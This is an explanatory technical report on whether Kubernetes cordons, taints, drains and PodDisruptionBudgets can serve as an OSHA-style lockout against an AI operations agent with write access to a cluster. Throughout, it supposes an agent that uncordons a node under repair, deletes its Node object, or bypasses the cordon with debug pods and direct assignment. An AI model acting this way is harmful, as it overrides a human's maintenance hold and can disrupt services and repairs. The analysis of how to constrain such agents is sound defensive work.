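# Kubernetes node cordoning and draining as a lockout against AI operations agents

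## What is a cordon, and what would a lockout require?

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across a group of machines, called a cluster, and chooses which machine runs each piece of an application. An operator who wants to repair a machine can cordon it, which tells Kubernetes to place no new work there, or drain it, which also moves the existing work elsewhere. American safety regulators use the term lockout for an older factory practice for repairs. Before reaching into a machine, a worker cuts its power at the switch, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key.

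The comparison matters more once an AI agent can also write to the cluster. The agent may mistake an out-of-service machine for a faulty one and return it to service while a person is still working on it. The question is whether a cordon can prevent this as a padlock would.

### The parts of a cluster

A node is one machine in the cluster, and it may be physical or virtual, according to *Nodes*, a page in the Kubernetes documentation. Applications are packaged in containers, and the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node is a pod, which holds one or more containers. Operators usually run several identical pods of an application, called replicas, so that losing one does not stop the service. Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which starts the pods and reports on the node's health.

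The scheduler picks a node for each new pod. Among other checks, it makes sure that the total resources requested by all the containers on a node don't exceed what the node has. The scheduler, the kubelets and the human operators all work through the API server, which handles nearly every read and change of cluster state. People mostly reach it with a command-line tool, kubectl.

For each request, the API server checks who the caller is and what that caller may do. Role-based access control (RBAC) sets what callers may do by granting a user or program verbs such as get, patch and delete on kinds of object. A patch changes only some fields of an object. A program normally acts under a service account, which is a cluster identity for programs. An operations agent is an AI system that diagnoses and repairs infrastructure by calling tools. This report concerns agents with write access to the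 cluster. The current version of Kubernetes is 1.37, released on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026).

### Cordon, drain and uncordon

To cordon a node, an operator types `kubectl cordon` and the node's name. The command sets the node's `spec.unschedulable` field to true, which stops the scheduler from placing new pods there. Pods already on the node keep running. The command can cordon many nodes at once with a selector, but Kubernetes' *kubectl cordon* page lists no option for recording a reason or the name of the person who wants the node left alone.

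A drain begins with the same step and then empties the node. For each pod, kubectl sends an eviction request, which the API server rejects if removing the pod would leave too many pods of one application down at once. Evicted pods get time to shut down properly. Kubernetes' *kubectl drain* reference page warns operators not to work on the machine until the command completes. According to Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node*, once the command returns without an error, the operator can power down the machine or, on a cloud platform, delete it.

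If the node stayed in the cluster during the repair, the operator runs `kubectl uncordon` afterwards to clear the flag. The scheduler can then place new pods on the node, but the old pods do not come back automatically.

Software Heritage, an archive of the world's source code, publishes its routine for system administrators as the *Kubernetes Maintenance Procedure*. One human operator drains one node at a time, updates it or replaces its hardware, and then uncordons it. In between, the node shows the status "SchedulingDisabled". The procedure assumes that the operator who drained the node will also uncordon it, which is probably good enough among a few administrators who all follow the same page.

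### Dana's repair

Dana, an engineer, has to replace the network card in node-7. An application called checkout has four replicas, two of them on that node. When Dana drains the node, those two pods shut down, Kubernetes creates two replacements to restore the total to four, and the scheduler places them on other nodes if there is room. Dana then switches the machine off and opens it.

The same cluster has an operations agent with its own service account and permission to patch nodes. Dana's company has told it to clear alerts. Suppose the other nodes are nearly full, so the two replacement pods can't be scheduled, checkout runs at half capacity, and an alert goes off. The agent looks for spare capacity and finds an empty node, where a single flag is keeping the pods from being scheduled. Its permission to patch nodes allows it to clear that flag.

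If the agent clears the flag while node-7 is switched off, nothing happens at first, because the scheduler does not place pods on an unhealthy node. When Dana boots the machine to test the new card, the kubelet reports in and the node looks healthy. With the flag gone, the two waiting checkout pods land on it. Dana still believes the machine is empty and cuts the power again to reseat the card, which takes down both pods. By default, Kubernetes waits five minutes after marking an unreachable node's condition as unknown before it starts to evict the pods there, so checkout could be back at half strength for longer than that. This can happen even though Dana followed the documentation and the agent followed its instructions.

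Later a second engineer, Lee, also needs node-7 out of service for a separate job. Both engineers then depend on the same flag, and either can clear it when their own work is done.

### Lockout and tagout

The US federal rule on lockout is *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1989. It covers the servicing of machines that could injure someone by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. Before anyone services such a machine, the employer must ensure that it is cut off from its energy source and cannot run.

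OSHA requires a lockout to cut off energy with an "energy isolating device", a mechanical part that physically stops the energy, such as a manual circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a valve in a pipe. It expressly excludes push buttons, selector switches and other parts of the control circuit. A stop button sends a signal, and another signal can start the machine again, but the machine can't start while an open breaker cuts off its power.

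A lock or a tag then goes on the isolating device. The lock holds the device in the off position and must be strong enough that removing it without the key takes excessive force or unusual means, such as bolt cutters. The tag is a label with a warning such as "Do Not Operate". Its fastening, typically a nylon cable tie, must withstand 50 pounds of force so that the tag does not fall off by accident, but the tag does not physically stop anyone from throwing the switch. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". An employer may rely on tags if the device cannot take a lock. If it can, the employer must show that tags, together with extra measures such as removing a valve handle, protect workers as well as locks would.

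One provision has required since January 1990 that isolating devices on newly installed machines be designed to accept a lock. Even careful workers can't lock out a machine if its switch has no place for a padlock. Much of the Kubernetes question is whether the unschedulable flag accepts a lock or could be made to.

OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, a sample that employers may adapt, gives the order of work. The worker tells everyone affected, stops the machine with its normal controls, opens the isolating devices and locks them with individually assigned locks. The worker then releases stored energy, such as the charge in a capacitor or the pressure in a hose. To test the isolation, the worker checks that nobody is in the way and presses the start button. If nothing moves, the isolation is good, and the worker returns the button to off. When the repair is over, the worker checks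 that tools and people are clear, removes the lock and tells the others.

Only the employee who put on a lock may remove it, with a narrow exception for when that employee is absent. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Lockout/Tagout* (2002), a booklet for employers, explains that people can die when someone else removes their lock and restores the power without their knowledge.

OSHA's lockout rule probably doesn't legally apply to Dana's repair. It exempts equipment with a cord and plug if unplugging it controls the hazard and the person doing the repair has sole control of the plug, which is true of many servers on a workbench. A cordon also protects checkout and the repair rather than Dana's fingers. The rule is still useful as a worked-out design, which regulators wrote for people whose lives depend on a colleague not flipping a switch.

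Taken literally, though, that design would exclude a cordon, since a software flag is much closer to a selector switch than to a breaker. This exclusion is disputed. The rule's 1989 text was based on the premise that control systems can fail or switch on unexpectedly, but a federal appeals court held in 1996 that employers need no lockout where they can show that automated systems rule out an unexpected start. In 2026, 3E, a compliance-information company, reported that OSHA planned to propose an update to the rule in November, after other countries had increasingly accepted computer-based controls. The American Society of Safety Professionals told 3E that a method should be judged by whether it demonstrably reduces risk as much as a lock does, whatever its form.

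Computer-based lockouts can also go wrong. Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has handled hundreds of investigations into workplace deaths, told 3E about an accident involving one. A contractor and a host employer misunderstood each other about the shutdown procedure, and a crew powered down a computer. Equipment that the workers believed was off came back on while an electrician was working on it, and the electrician barely survived. A lockout can still be software, but it counts as a lockout only if it does each of the jobs that the padlock does.

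### Six tests

Those jobs yield six tests for a cordon or anything built on one. Five come almost directly from the rule. The other, fifth on the list, covers restarts and automation and follows the rule more loosely, because a padlock has no software around it that might put the switch back.

1. **It blocks the dangerous operation.** A lock makes starting the machine impossible, where a tag only forbids it. For Dana the dangerous operation is the arrival of work on node-7, by any route, before the repair is finished.

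2. **It names its owner.** OSHA requires every lock and tag to show which employee applied it. Keene State College, in a lockout procedure of its own, also has the date, the purpose and the worker's contact details posted at the lock. In a cluster the name has to come from an authenticated login, since anyone with write access could type "Dana" into a text field.

3. **Only that owner can release it.** This test concerns what others are able to do, and their instructions do not count towards it. If the agent has orders to leave cordons alone but could still clear one, Dana has a tag. It may be a well-respected tag, and with a well-behaved agent it may work every time, but it remains a tag.

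4. **It admits several holders.** When a crew works on one machine, each worker hangs a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device and takes it off on leaving, so the power stays off until the last of them has finished. Dana and Lee need the same from node-7.

5. **It survives restarts and automation.** OSHA wants locks that last as long as the job does in whatever surroundings they hang in, and tags that stay legible in damp or corrosive air. A cluster wears things away differently. Machines reboot in the middle of a repair, and programs keep resetting objects to the state that some configuration file prescribes. Dana's claim on node-7 has to outlast both.

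6. **It can be verified.** Dana needs an equivalent of pressing the start button: an attempt to put a pod on node-7, say, or to uncordon it under the agent's service account, with a refusal as the result. One attempt at the outset may not be enough. Where stored energy could build up again, OSHA has the worker go on checking until the job is done, and permissions in a cluster can change during an afternoon's repair just as pressure can return to a pipe.

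## What does a cordon stop, and what does it let through?

A cordon makes the scheduler skip node-7 when it places ordinary new pods. Other programs can also start work on a machine, and most of them never check whether it is cordoned.

### From the flag to the taint

When Dana runs `kubectl cordon node-7`, kubectl reads the Node object, which is the cluster's record of the machine, and checks whether `spec.unschedulable` is already true. If it isn't, kubectl sends the API server a patch to set it to true. In the kubectl source code from Kubernetes (2019), kubectl creates the patch by comparing the object before and after the change, so the patch normally contains only that field. Uncordoning runs the same code with the value false. If Lee cordons node-7 an hour after Dana, kubectl finds the flag already set and changes nothing, so the Node object has no record of Lee's cordon.

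The scheduler picks a node for a waiting pod by filtering out the nodes that can't take it and then scoring the rest. Kubernetes' *Scheduler Configuration* lists a default filter called NodeUnschedulable, which drops nodes whose flag is true. A taint is a mark on a node that repels pods, and a toleration is a pod's declared exemption from it. According to Kubernetes' *package nodeunschedulable* (2025), the filter makes one exception, for pods that tolerate the taint `node.kubernetes.io/unschedulable` with the effect NoSchedule. If the filters rule out every node, the pod stays pending, like the two checkout pods in Dana's cluster.

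That taint appears on node-7 soon after the cordon. The node controller, one of the control plane programs that manage the cluster as a whole, adds the taint when it detects the flag, as the maintenance guide *Kubernetes node drain and cordon* explains. The controller removes the taint once someone clears the flag. A second default filter, TaintToleration, compares each node's taints with the pod's tolerations. So after a cordon, two filters block new pods, and the same toleration gets a pod past both.

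The duplication exists because the flag is older than taints. In *Avoid Changing Unhealthy Node's Spec as Unschedulable*, the Red Hat engineer Raz calls the flag a leftover that remains only because removing it would change the API. Raz also writes that the scheduler checks only taints, but the documentation for the NodeUnschedulable filter contradicts this. The difference matters a little to Dana because the scheduler should still keep ordinary pods off node-7 if the agent removes the taint but leaves the flag.

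### How taints and tolerations work

A taint has a key, an optional value and an effect. Dana could add a custom one with `kubectl taint nodes node-7 example.com/repair=dana:NoSchedule` and remove it by running the same command with a minus sign at the end.

A taint's effect determines what happens to pods that don't tolerate the taint, and Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* defines three effects. NoSchedule keeps new pods off the node and leaves running ones alone. With PreferNoSchedule, the scheduler tries to avoid the node but may still use it. This would be nearly useless to Dana, because the other nodes are nearly full and the scheduler would probably send the checkout pods to node-7 anyway. NoExecute keeps new pods off and also removes the ones already running.

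A pod can tolerate a NoExecute taint for a limited time, set in seconds by the `tolerationSeconds` field. If the value is 3600, the pod keeps running for an hour after the taint appears, and Kubernetes then evicts it unless someone has removed the taint. A pod that tolerates the taint without a time limit stays indefinitely.

A toleration matches a taint if their keys and effects agree and their values satisfy the toleration's operator. The default operator, Equal, requires the values to be the same, while Exists accepts any value. A toleration that omits the effect covers all effects, and one that omits the key (which only Exists permits) covers all keys. A toleration containing only `operator: Exists` therefore matches every taint on every node, including any custom taint Dana might create.

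If a node has several taints, Kubernetes ignores those that the pod tolerates and applies the rest. A pod that tolerates the cordon's taint but not Dana's custom taint can't be scheduled on node-7. A pod that tolerates both can be, but the scheduler may place it on another node.

### What a custom taint adds to a cordon

A custom taint helps mainly because `kubectl uncordon` clears the flag but leaves the taint in place. In iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, an exercise for people learning Kubernetes, an incident is over and the node is healthy, but all three replicas of an application are still pending. The scheduler rejects the pods because the node is unschedulable and has a taint named `kubelings/maintenance` that they don't tolerate. Uncordoning the node without removing the taint would leave all three pending. If Dana had added a taint like that to node-7, the agent's uncordon in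 the earlier story would not have let the checkout pods in.

A custom key also distinguishes one party's reason for tainting a node from another's. Karpenter, a program that adds and removes machines to suit the workload, used the ordinary cordon taint on nodes it was about to remove. If it crashed halfway, it left nodes cordoned. After restarting, it couldn't distinguish its own cordons from those of a person or another program, so it couldn't safely clear any of them. No user had reported the problem, but Karpenter was about to start handling many nodes at once, and in the worst case a crash could have left every node in a cluster cordoned. Its developers chose their own taint, `karpenter.sh/disruption=disrupting:NoSchedule`. They noted that Cluster Autoscaler, another program that resizes clusters, already had one.

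A custom taint is more specific than a cordon, and a program written only to uncordon nodes will leave it alone. In OSHA's terms, though, it is still a tag rather than a lock. The taint is in the same Node object as the cordon flag, so the agent's permission to patch nodes covers both. An agent that reads the scheduler's message about an untolerated taint can remove the taint with one more command.

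### Pods that still arrive

A DaemonSet is an object that makes Kubernetes run one copy of a pod on every node, or on every node of a given kind. Operators use DaemonSets for services that run per machine, such as networking, log collection and monitoring. Kubernetes automatically gives DaemonSet pods a toleration for the cordon's taint, so they can start on a cordoned node. If the agent rolls out a new monitoring tool as a DaemonSet while Dana is testing the card, a copy starts on node-7.

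A custom taint blocks DaemonSet pods better than a cordon does, because they don't tolerate it by default. But a DaemonSet's manifest can include a toleration for it, and network plugins commonly carry a blanket toleration. This partly helps Dana, because a NoExecute taint that evicted the networking pod would make it harder to test a new network card under normal conditions.

Any other pod can carry a toleration for the cordon's taint too. If the agent is allowed to edit checkout's Deployment, the object that describes the application's replicas, it can add a toleration to the pod template without changing the node. The scheduler may then place the new pods on node-7 with the flag still set.

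The template can also skip the scheduler by setting `spec.nodeName`, the field that records which node a pod belongs to. Normally the scheduler fills in this field, but whoever creates the pod can do so instead. The API server accepts the pod, and the kubelet on the named node starts it without the scheduler's filters running. GoLinuxCloud's *Cordon, Drain and Uncordon Kubernetes Nodes*, a worked lab on Kubernetes 1.36.3, uses the field to pin two test pods to the node it later drains, and lists direct assignment as an exception to a cordon. A cluster can also run a custom second scheduler, which need not check the cordon flag.

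The kubelet runs some checks of its own before it starts a pod. According to the engineering blog ahmet.im, it enforces rules such as node selectors, which restrict a pod to nodes with certain labels, but not NoSchedule taints. The blog's author isn't sure why. According to the Kubernetes documentation, however, the kubelet ejects a directly assigned pod from a node with a NoExecute taint unless the pod tolerates that taint.

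An operations agent could easily get past all of this by accident. The standard command for inspecting a machine, `kubectl debug node/node-7`, creates a pod with the node's name already set and a toleration for every taint, and mounts the machine's disk inside it. An agent investigating why node-7 keeps disappearing might well run this command first. Neither the cordon nor any taint would stop the pod from starting once the machine is up.

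Static pods also bypass the API server. The kubelet watches a directory on the machine's disk and starts a pod for each description in it. Control-plane programs often run this way. The scheduler isn't involved, and the kubelet gives these pods a toleration for every NoExecute taint. To add a static pod, the agent would need to write to node-7's disk, either through a remote login or a pod that mounts the right directory, such as the debugging pod above.

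### Actions that need no new pod

Pods that a cordon leaves running can also survive a restart. According to ahmet.im, a pod on a node with a NoSchedule taint keeps running when the kubelet restarts. If Dana only cordons node-7 and then reboots it, its two checkout pods can start again after the reboot.

A NoExecute taint removes running pods that don't tolerate it. The taint eviction controller, a control-plane program, deletes them without regard to any limit on how many replicas may be down at once. Kubernetes' *KEP-3902* (2023), the design proposal that split this controller from the node controller, notes that operators can switch it off. If they do, the taint no longer removes running pods.

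Even with the controller on, a deletion takes effect only when the kubelet receives the instruction. If node-7 has lost its connection, the API server can't deliver it, and the containers may keep running while the cluster lists them as terminating. This could well happen to Dana, because the faulty part is the network card.

The agent can also use `kubectl exec` to run commands inside an existing pod. The cordon doesn't block this, because the command creates no pod for the scheduler to place. Suppose Dana has booted node-7 to test the card, and the agent opens a shell in the networking pod to investigate packet loss. Depending on that pod's privileges, the agent could change the machine's network settings during Dana's test.

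A cordon does not stop an agent from rebooting a node or switching it off. Kubernetes recommends cordoning a node to prepare it for a reboot. If node-7 were a virtual machine, an agent with credentials for the cloud provider could restart or delete it without going through the API server. If it were a physical server, the agent would usually go through a remote management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the server on and off.

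An ordinary reboot doesn't clear the flag, because it is stored in the cluster's record of the node, not on the machine. Deleting that record removes the flag and all the taints. Suppose the agent notices that node-7 has been unreachable for an hour, concludes that the entry is stale and runs `kubectl delete node node-7`. After about a minute, Kubernetes force-deletes the pods assigned to that node, without a graceful shutdown. When Dana next boots the machine, the kubelet by default registers the node with the API server again and sets only the taints listed in its start-up options, so node-7 is open for scheduling even though nobody uncordoned it.

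Programs can do the same without an agent. In a cloud cluster, the node controller checks with the provider whether an unhealthy node's virtual machine still exists, and deletes the node if it doesn't. Karpenter's developers expected nodes left cordoned by a crash to come up for removal again soon, so a cordon doesn't stop a machine from being removed when the cluster scales down.

### What the agent can do to node-7

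The table shows the effect of each protection used alone. The two taint columns assume a custom key that no existing pod tolerates, and the last one also assumes the taint eviction controller is running.

| Agent's action | Stopped by the cordon? | Stopped by a NoSchedule taint? | Stopped by a NoExecute taint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary checkout replicas through the scheduler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
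| Run `kubectl uncordon`, then add replicas | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the flag and all taints, then add replicas | No | No | No |
| Roll out a new DaemonSet | No | Yes, unless its pods tolerate the taint | Yes, unless its pods tolerate the taint |
| Create a pod with a blanket toleration | No | No | No |
| Create a pod with `spec.nodeName` set to node-7 | No | No | Yes, unless the pod tolerates the taint |
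| Run `kubectl debug node/node-7` | No | No | No |
| Put a static pod's file on the machine's disk | No | No | No |
| Leave existing pods running | No | No | Yes, unless they tolerate the taint |
| Run a command in an existing pod | No | No | Only if the taint has removed the pod |
| Reboot or power off the machine | No | No | No |
| Delete the Node object or the machine | No | No | No |

### Which of Dana's hazards the cordon isolates

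In the earlier story, two checkout pods landed on a machine that Dana was about to switch off again. The cordon prevents this while the flag stays set, provided that the pods have no special toleration and go through the default scheduler, as most application pods do. The DaemonSet exception is a smaller problem because those pods mainly serve the machine they run on. Customers would rarely notice if Dana switched off a node running only a log collector.

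The cordon doesn't move the two checkout pods already running on node-7. If Dana cordons the node and then unplugs it, checkout loses half its replicas, which is why the documented procedure includes a drain. The cordon also doesn't protect the test of the new card from an agent that opens a shell on the machine.

A cordon fails the first of the six tests, which requires a block on work arriving by any route. The scheduler checks the flag, but the kubelet will run a pod without checking it. How much this matters depends on the agent's other permissions. If its only write permission were to scale existing applications, the cordon would block nearly all the work it could send to node-7. If it can create pods or edit Deployments, it can put work there while the flag is still true. Dana's agent can patch nodes, so it can remove the cordon itself.

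## What does a drain add, and whom do PodDisruptionBudgets protect?

A drain moves the two checkout pods that a cordon leaves running on node-7, but the API server may refuse to evict them if that would violate a PodDisruptionBudget (PDB), a limit set by checkout's own team. The PDB keeps checkout available to its customers, which sometimes means Dana has to wait.

### What `kubectl drain` does

The drain command cordons the node, lists the pods on it and works out which ones it can evict. It stops with an error if it finds certain kinds of pod, unless the operator adds an option.

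| Pods on the node | Default behaviour | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Managed by a Deployment or a similar controller | Evicts them | None needed |
| Managed by a DaemonSet | Stops with an error | `--ignore-daemonsets` leaves them running and continues |
| Static pods | Leaves them running | None |
| Not managed by any controller | Stops with an error | `--force` removes them, and nothing recreates them |
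| Using an emptyDir volume | Stops with an error | `--delete-emptydir-data` evicts them and their data is lost |

An emptyDir volume is scratch space that Kubernetes deletes along with the pod. kubectl skips DaemonSet pods because their controller would replace them at once, and static pods because the API server holds only a copy of each, called a mirror pod. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* (2024), a proposal for a new eviction system, notes that many administrators override the defaults for unmanaged pods and emptyDir volumes.

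If a required option is missing, kubectl exits before evicting any pods but leaves the node cordoned. Node-7 runs networking and logging pods from DaemonSets, so Dana types `kubectl drain node-7 --ignore-daemonsets`.

kubectl then sends an eviction request for each remaining pod. If the API server accepts, it marks the pod for deletion, and the kubelet shuts the pod down within the pod's own grace period, which is 30 seconds by default. If the eviction would break a PDB, the API server refuses with HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests", and kubectl tries again five seconds later. It handles the pods in parallel, so one refusal doesn't hold up the others.

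The command finishes when every pod on its list is gone. By default it has no time limit, so it can keep retrying for days. With `--timeout=15m`, kubectl stops after fifteen minutes and reports an error, but the evicted pods stay evicted and the node stays cordoned.

### What a successful drain guarantees

If the command returns without an error, the pods selected for eviction have left node-7, so Dana can switch the machine off without interrupting them.

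The guarantee covers only those pods at that moment. DaemonSet pods and static pods are still running. kubectl has exited, so the drain no longer keeps the node empty, and Dana has only the cordon from then on. Kubernetes 1.37 adds experimental status conditions for nodes, including one called Drained, but Kubernetes describes them as a way to publish a node's state to other programs.

kubectl also lists the node's pods only once, after the cordon, and doesn't refresh the list if all the evictions succeed. A pod that lands on node-7 during the drain isn't on the list, so kubectl will report success with that pod still running.

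### How a PodDisruptionBudget works

A PDB is an object that an application's team creates in the cluster. It picks out the application's pods by their labels and sets either a minimum number that must stay available or a maximum that may be unavailable. The API server applies a simple formula to each eviction request:

allowed disruptions = healthy pods − required healthy pods

Kubernetes subtracts the required number of healthy pods, meaning pods marked ready to work, from the current number. If the result is zero or less, the API server refuses the eviction. If the team sets a maximum unavailable, Kubernetes finds the required number by subtracting that maximum from the number of replicas the application is supposed to have. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives the example of an application with five replicas and a budget that allows it to run with four, so the API server permits only one voluntary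 disruption at a time.

Suppose checkout's PDB requires three available pods. Its four replicas are checkout-a and checkout-b on node-7, checkout-c on node-3 and checkout-d on node-5. All four are healthy, so the number of allowed disruptions is 4 − 3 = 1. If the other nodes have room, Dana's drain goes like this:

| Event | Healthy pods | Allowed disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dana starts the drain | 4 | 1 |
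| The API server accepts the eviction of checkout-a | 3 | 0 |
| The API server refuses the eviction of checkout-b with status 429 | 3 | 0 |
| A replacement, checkout-e, becomes ready on node-5 | 4 | 1 |
| kubectl retries, and the API server accepts the eviction of checkout-b | 3 | 0 |
| A replacement, checkout-f, becomes ready on another node | 4 | 1 |

The drain returns once checkout-b has shut down, even if checkout-f isn't ready. Checkout has at least three healthy pods throughout the drain. Without a budget, kubectl would have evicted both pods at once, and checkout would have had only two healthy pods until the replacements started.

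Pods that are down for other reasons count against the budget too. If checkout-d crashes just before Dana starts, only three pods are healthy, the number of allowed disruptions is zero, and the drain can't evict either pod on node-7. Pods also count against the budget when they are taken down by a rolling update, in which Kubernetes replaces an application's pods with a new version a few at a time, although the PDB doesn't limit the update itself.

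Dana's faulty network card could itself block the drain. If it drops enough traffic, checkout-a and checkout-b could keep running but fail their readiness checks, leaving checkout with two healthy pods when it needs three. By default, the API server won't evict even the failing pods until the application recovers, which may not happen until Dana replaces the card. Kubernetes therefore recommends setting the budget's unhealthy pod eviction policy to AlwaysAllow, which lets a drain remove pods that are running but not healthy.

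### When no other node has room

In the earlier story, checkout fell to half capacity because it had no PDB and the other nodes were nearly full. With a PDB that requires at least three healthy pods, the API server still accepts the eviction of checkout-a, and its replacement, checkout-e, stays pending because no node has room for it. That leaves three healthy pods and no allowed disruptions, so checkout-b stays on node-7. Customers are better off, with three pods serving them instead of two. But Dana can't open the machine, and kubectl keeps retrying the eviction every five seconds.

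The Kubernetes documentation describes a similar case in a three-node cluster. An administrator drains one node and starts draining another, but the cluster has no room for a replacement pod, so the drain blocks. The administrator then has to add a node back to the cluster to continue. In Dana's cluster, node-7 is the easiest node to add back, so an agent told to fix checkout has a reason to uncordon it.

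If the agent does so while Dana's drain is still retrying, the result is worse than a stalled drain:

1. The agent uncordons node-7, and the scheduler places checkout-e there, in the space that checkout-a left.
2. checkout-e becomes ready, so checkout has four healthy pods again and the number of allowed disruptions returns to one.
3. kubectl retries checkout-b, and this time the API server accepts.
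4. Both pods on kubectl's original list are now gone, so kubectl reports that node-7 is drained.

Node-7 is now open for scheduling and is running a checkout pod, and it may run a second once the scheduler places checkout-f. Dana has seen a success message and may power the node off. Dana waited for the command to complete, as the documentation advises, but that did not prevent the problem. Dana can catch it by listing the pods on node-7 after the drain and checking that the node is still cordoned, though the agent could uncordon it a minute later.

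### The agent's drain uses the same budget

A PDB covers all of an application's pods, wherever they run. Suppose the agent starts draining node-3 for an operating system update while Dana is draining node-7. The two drains share one allowed disruption, which the API server gives to whichever eviction request arrives first.

If the agent's request to evict checkout-c arrives first, the API server refuses both of Dana's requests. The agent's drain has to evict only one checkout pod, so it can finish even if the replacement is never scheduled. Dana's drain can't evict either of its checkout pods until the replacement is ready. The agent has also made the replacement harder to schedule, because node-3 and node-7 are now both cordoned and the pod has to fit on the remaining nodes.

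The API server handles eviction requests the same way whether they come from a person or a program, and whether the work is urgent or routine. Dana can learn from the 429 response that the eviction would violate the budget, but not that the agent's drain is the reason. Dana would have to notice that node-3 is also cordoned and work out the cause.

Still, without the shared budget, the two drains could have taken down three of checkout's four pods at once. The budget forces the drains to take turns, which helps when a person and an agent maintain the same cluster without coordinating.

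### Removing pods without consulting the budget

The API server checks the PDB when it receives an eviction request, but not when someone deletes a pod directly, so `kubectl delete pod checkout-b` works even when the number of allowed disruptions is zero. Deleting checkout's Deployment works too. Running `kubectl drain` with `--disable-eviction` also bypasses PDBs, because it deletes pods instead of evicting them.

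*Improving Pod Disruption and Node Lifecycle*, presented at KubeCon in 2026 by Sweet, Krepinsky and Hallisey, lists ten ways a pod can end, including eviction through the API, taints, deletion by a user, and removal by the kubelet when a machine runs short of memory or disk. The scheduler can also remove low-priority pods to make room for a more important one. It prefers pods that no budget protects, but it will break a budget if it can't find enough of them.

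So an agent with permission to delete pods can take checkout below three replicas. Dana can too, and might have good reason to if the card is failing and the alternative is an unplanned crash, but Dana would at least be doing it knowingly.

Strict budgets make this override tempting. If an application has one replica and its PDB requires one, the number of allowed disruptions is 1 − 1 = 0, and a drain can't succeed until someone adds a replica or loosens the budget. Autoscaling can produce the same result for part of the day. If checkout shrinks to three replicas at night and still needs three, Dana can't drain node-7 then, when the repair would disturb the fewest customers. The Kubernetes project reports that some administrators ignore such budgets, which can cause needless disruption or loss of data.

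### Are PDBs part of the lockout?

An operator who wants several layers of protection during a repair might reasonably include a PodDisruptionBudget (PDB), because the API server enforces it. The server refuses any eviction that would break the budget, whether the request comes from Dana, Lee or the agent. Most of the other protections around a cordon are requests that others can ignore.

But a PDB only limits how fast pods may leave a node, while the danger for Dana is that pods arrive. The API server doesn't check PDBs when the agent uncordons node-7, when the scheduler places a pod there, or when someone reboots the machine. If a checkout pod has landed on node-7 and Dana cuts the power, the pod dies. Kubernetes classes that as an involuntary disruption, which a PDB can't prevent.

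A hospital might require at least three of its four generators to be running at all times. This rule protects patients, and it may make a mechanic wait before shutting one down. But it doesn't stop anyone from starting the fourth generator while the mechanic has a hand inside it, and it even gives the control room operator a reason to do so if another generator fails.

The same can happen in Dana's cluster. If the agent uncordons node-7 and checkout pods land there, Dana has to drain the node again to restore the isolation, and this time the PDB may delay the drain by blocking eviction of the new pods.

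PDBs therefore don't help a cordon pass any of the six tests. They are still useful during a repair, because they keep checkout running while node-7 is out of service, and people have less reason to interfere with the node if the application stays up. But the checkout team owns the PDBs and may not know that Dana is repairing anything.

### Several requesters for one eviction

A PDB can block an eviction but can't notify the application that someone wants to move it, according to the slides for *The Future of Kubernetes Node Lifecycle*. A database that needs ten minutes to copy its data elsewhere gets no notice beyond its normal grace period. Kubernetes developers have designed a new interface, EvictionRequest, to give applications that notice. It also lets several parties register the same claim and lets each withdraw only its own part, as a lockout requires.

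Under Kubernetes' proposal, anyone who wants a pod moved creates an EvictionRequest object that identifies the pod, names the requester and states an intent, either Eviction or Withdrawn. A controller combines all the requests for one pod into a single Eviction object. Programs called responders, listed in advance in the pod's specification, then take turns preparing the pod or moving it, for example by starting a replacement first. A responder that reports no progress for 20 minutes loses its turn. If none removes the pod, a default responder makes an eviction request of the existing kind, and the PDB applies as before.

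A requester that no longer needs the eviction changes the intent to Withdrawn or deletes the request. The controller cancels the eviction only when every requester has withdrawn. In the proposal's example, a drain program and a descheduler, a program that moves badly placed pods, both request the eviction of the same pod. An administrator then cancels the drain and makes the node schedulable again, and the drain program withdraws its request. The eviction still goes ahead because the descheduler's request is still in place.

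A crew's lockbox works the same way. If Dana and Lee each had their own claim of this kind on node-7 instead of sharing one flag, Dana could finish and leave without ending Lee's claim.

An EvictionRequest won't keep node-7 cordoned for them, however, because it concerns a pod's departure and is complete once the pod has gone. In the proposal's example, the administrator uncordons the node while a request for the pod is still active, and nothing in the design prevents that. The developers also want to discourage purely precautionary requests, so that EvictionRequests don't become another kind of PDB.

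The eviction request API also keeps a weak record of who owns a request. According to Kubernetes' *eviction request v1alpha1*, the requester field holds a name such as `acme.io/foo`, which the requester supplies and can't change later. Fixing the name helps, but it doesn't establish who was logged in when the request arrived. Deleting a request counts as withdrawing it, so anyone with permission to delete Dana's request could withdraw it on Dana's behalf.

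An August copy of Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* puts the feature's first alpha, or experimental, version in v1.37, but the copy updated on 21 September puts it in v1.38. The work had already run late. In February, Křepinský's *Exception Request for KEP-4563* (2026) asked the release team for two more days to finish the proposal. In June, his second request, *Exception Request for KEP #4563* (2026), won three more days to get the work into v1.37.

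The v1.37 API reference, Kubernetes' *Lifecycle*, describes both new object types. But the release announcement doesn't mention them, and Kubernetes lists no EvictionRequestAPI switch among its feature gates, the settings that turn on experimental features. Most likely, the definitions went into v1.37 and the working feature moved to v1.38. Even then, `kubectl drain` may never use it, because the developers are considering a separate maintenance interface that would replace the command. For now, Dana's drain depends on ordinary eviction requests.

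## Who can uncordon a node, and does Kubernetes record who cordoned it?

Anyone with permission to cordon node-7 also has permission to uncordon it. The Node object has no field for who cordoned it, so neither Lee nor the agent can tell from looking at node-7 that Dana did.

### One permission for both commands

Cordoning and uncordoning a node both patch the same field, setting it to true or false respectively. According to Kubernetes' source code, if kubectl can't build the patch, it instead sends an update, which replaces the whole object.

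RBAC checks the caller, the verb, and the object's kind and name, but not the request body, which specifies whether to cordon or uncordon the node. A role that allows cordoning therefore also allows uncordoning. An administrator can run `kubectl auth can-i patch nodes` to check the agent's permissions, but can't check for uncordoning separately because RBAC has no such verb.

Kubernetes' built-in roles for application teams don't grant access to nodes. If the agent can patch them, someone either wrote a role that allows it or made the agent a cluster administrator. Dana's company could revoke the permission, but it would have to remove both patch and update, because with update alone the agent could still replace the Node object with a copy in which the flag is false.

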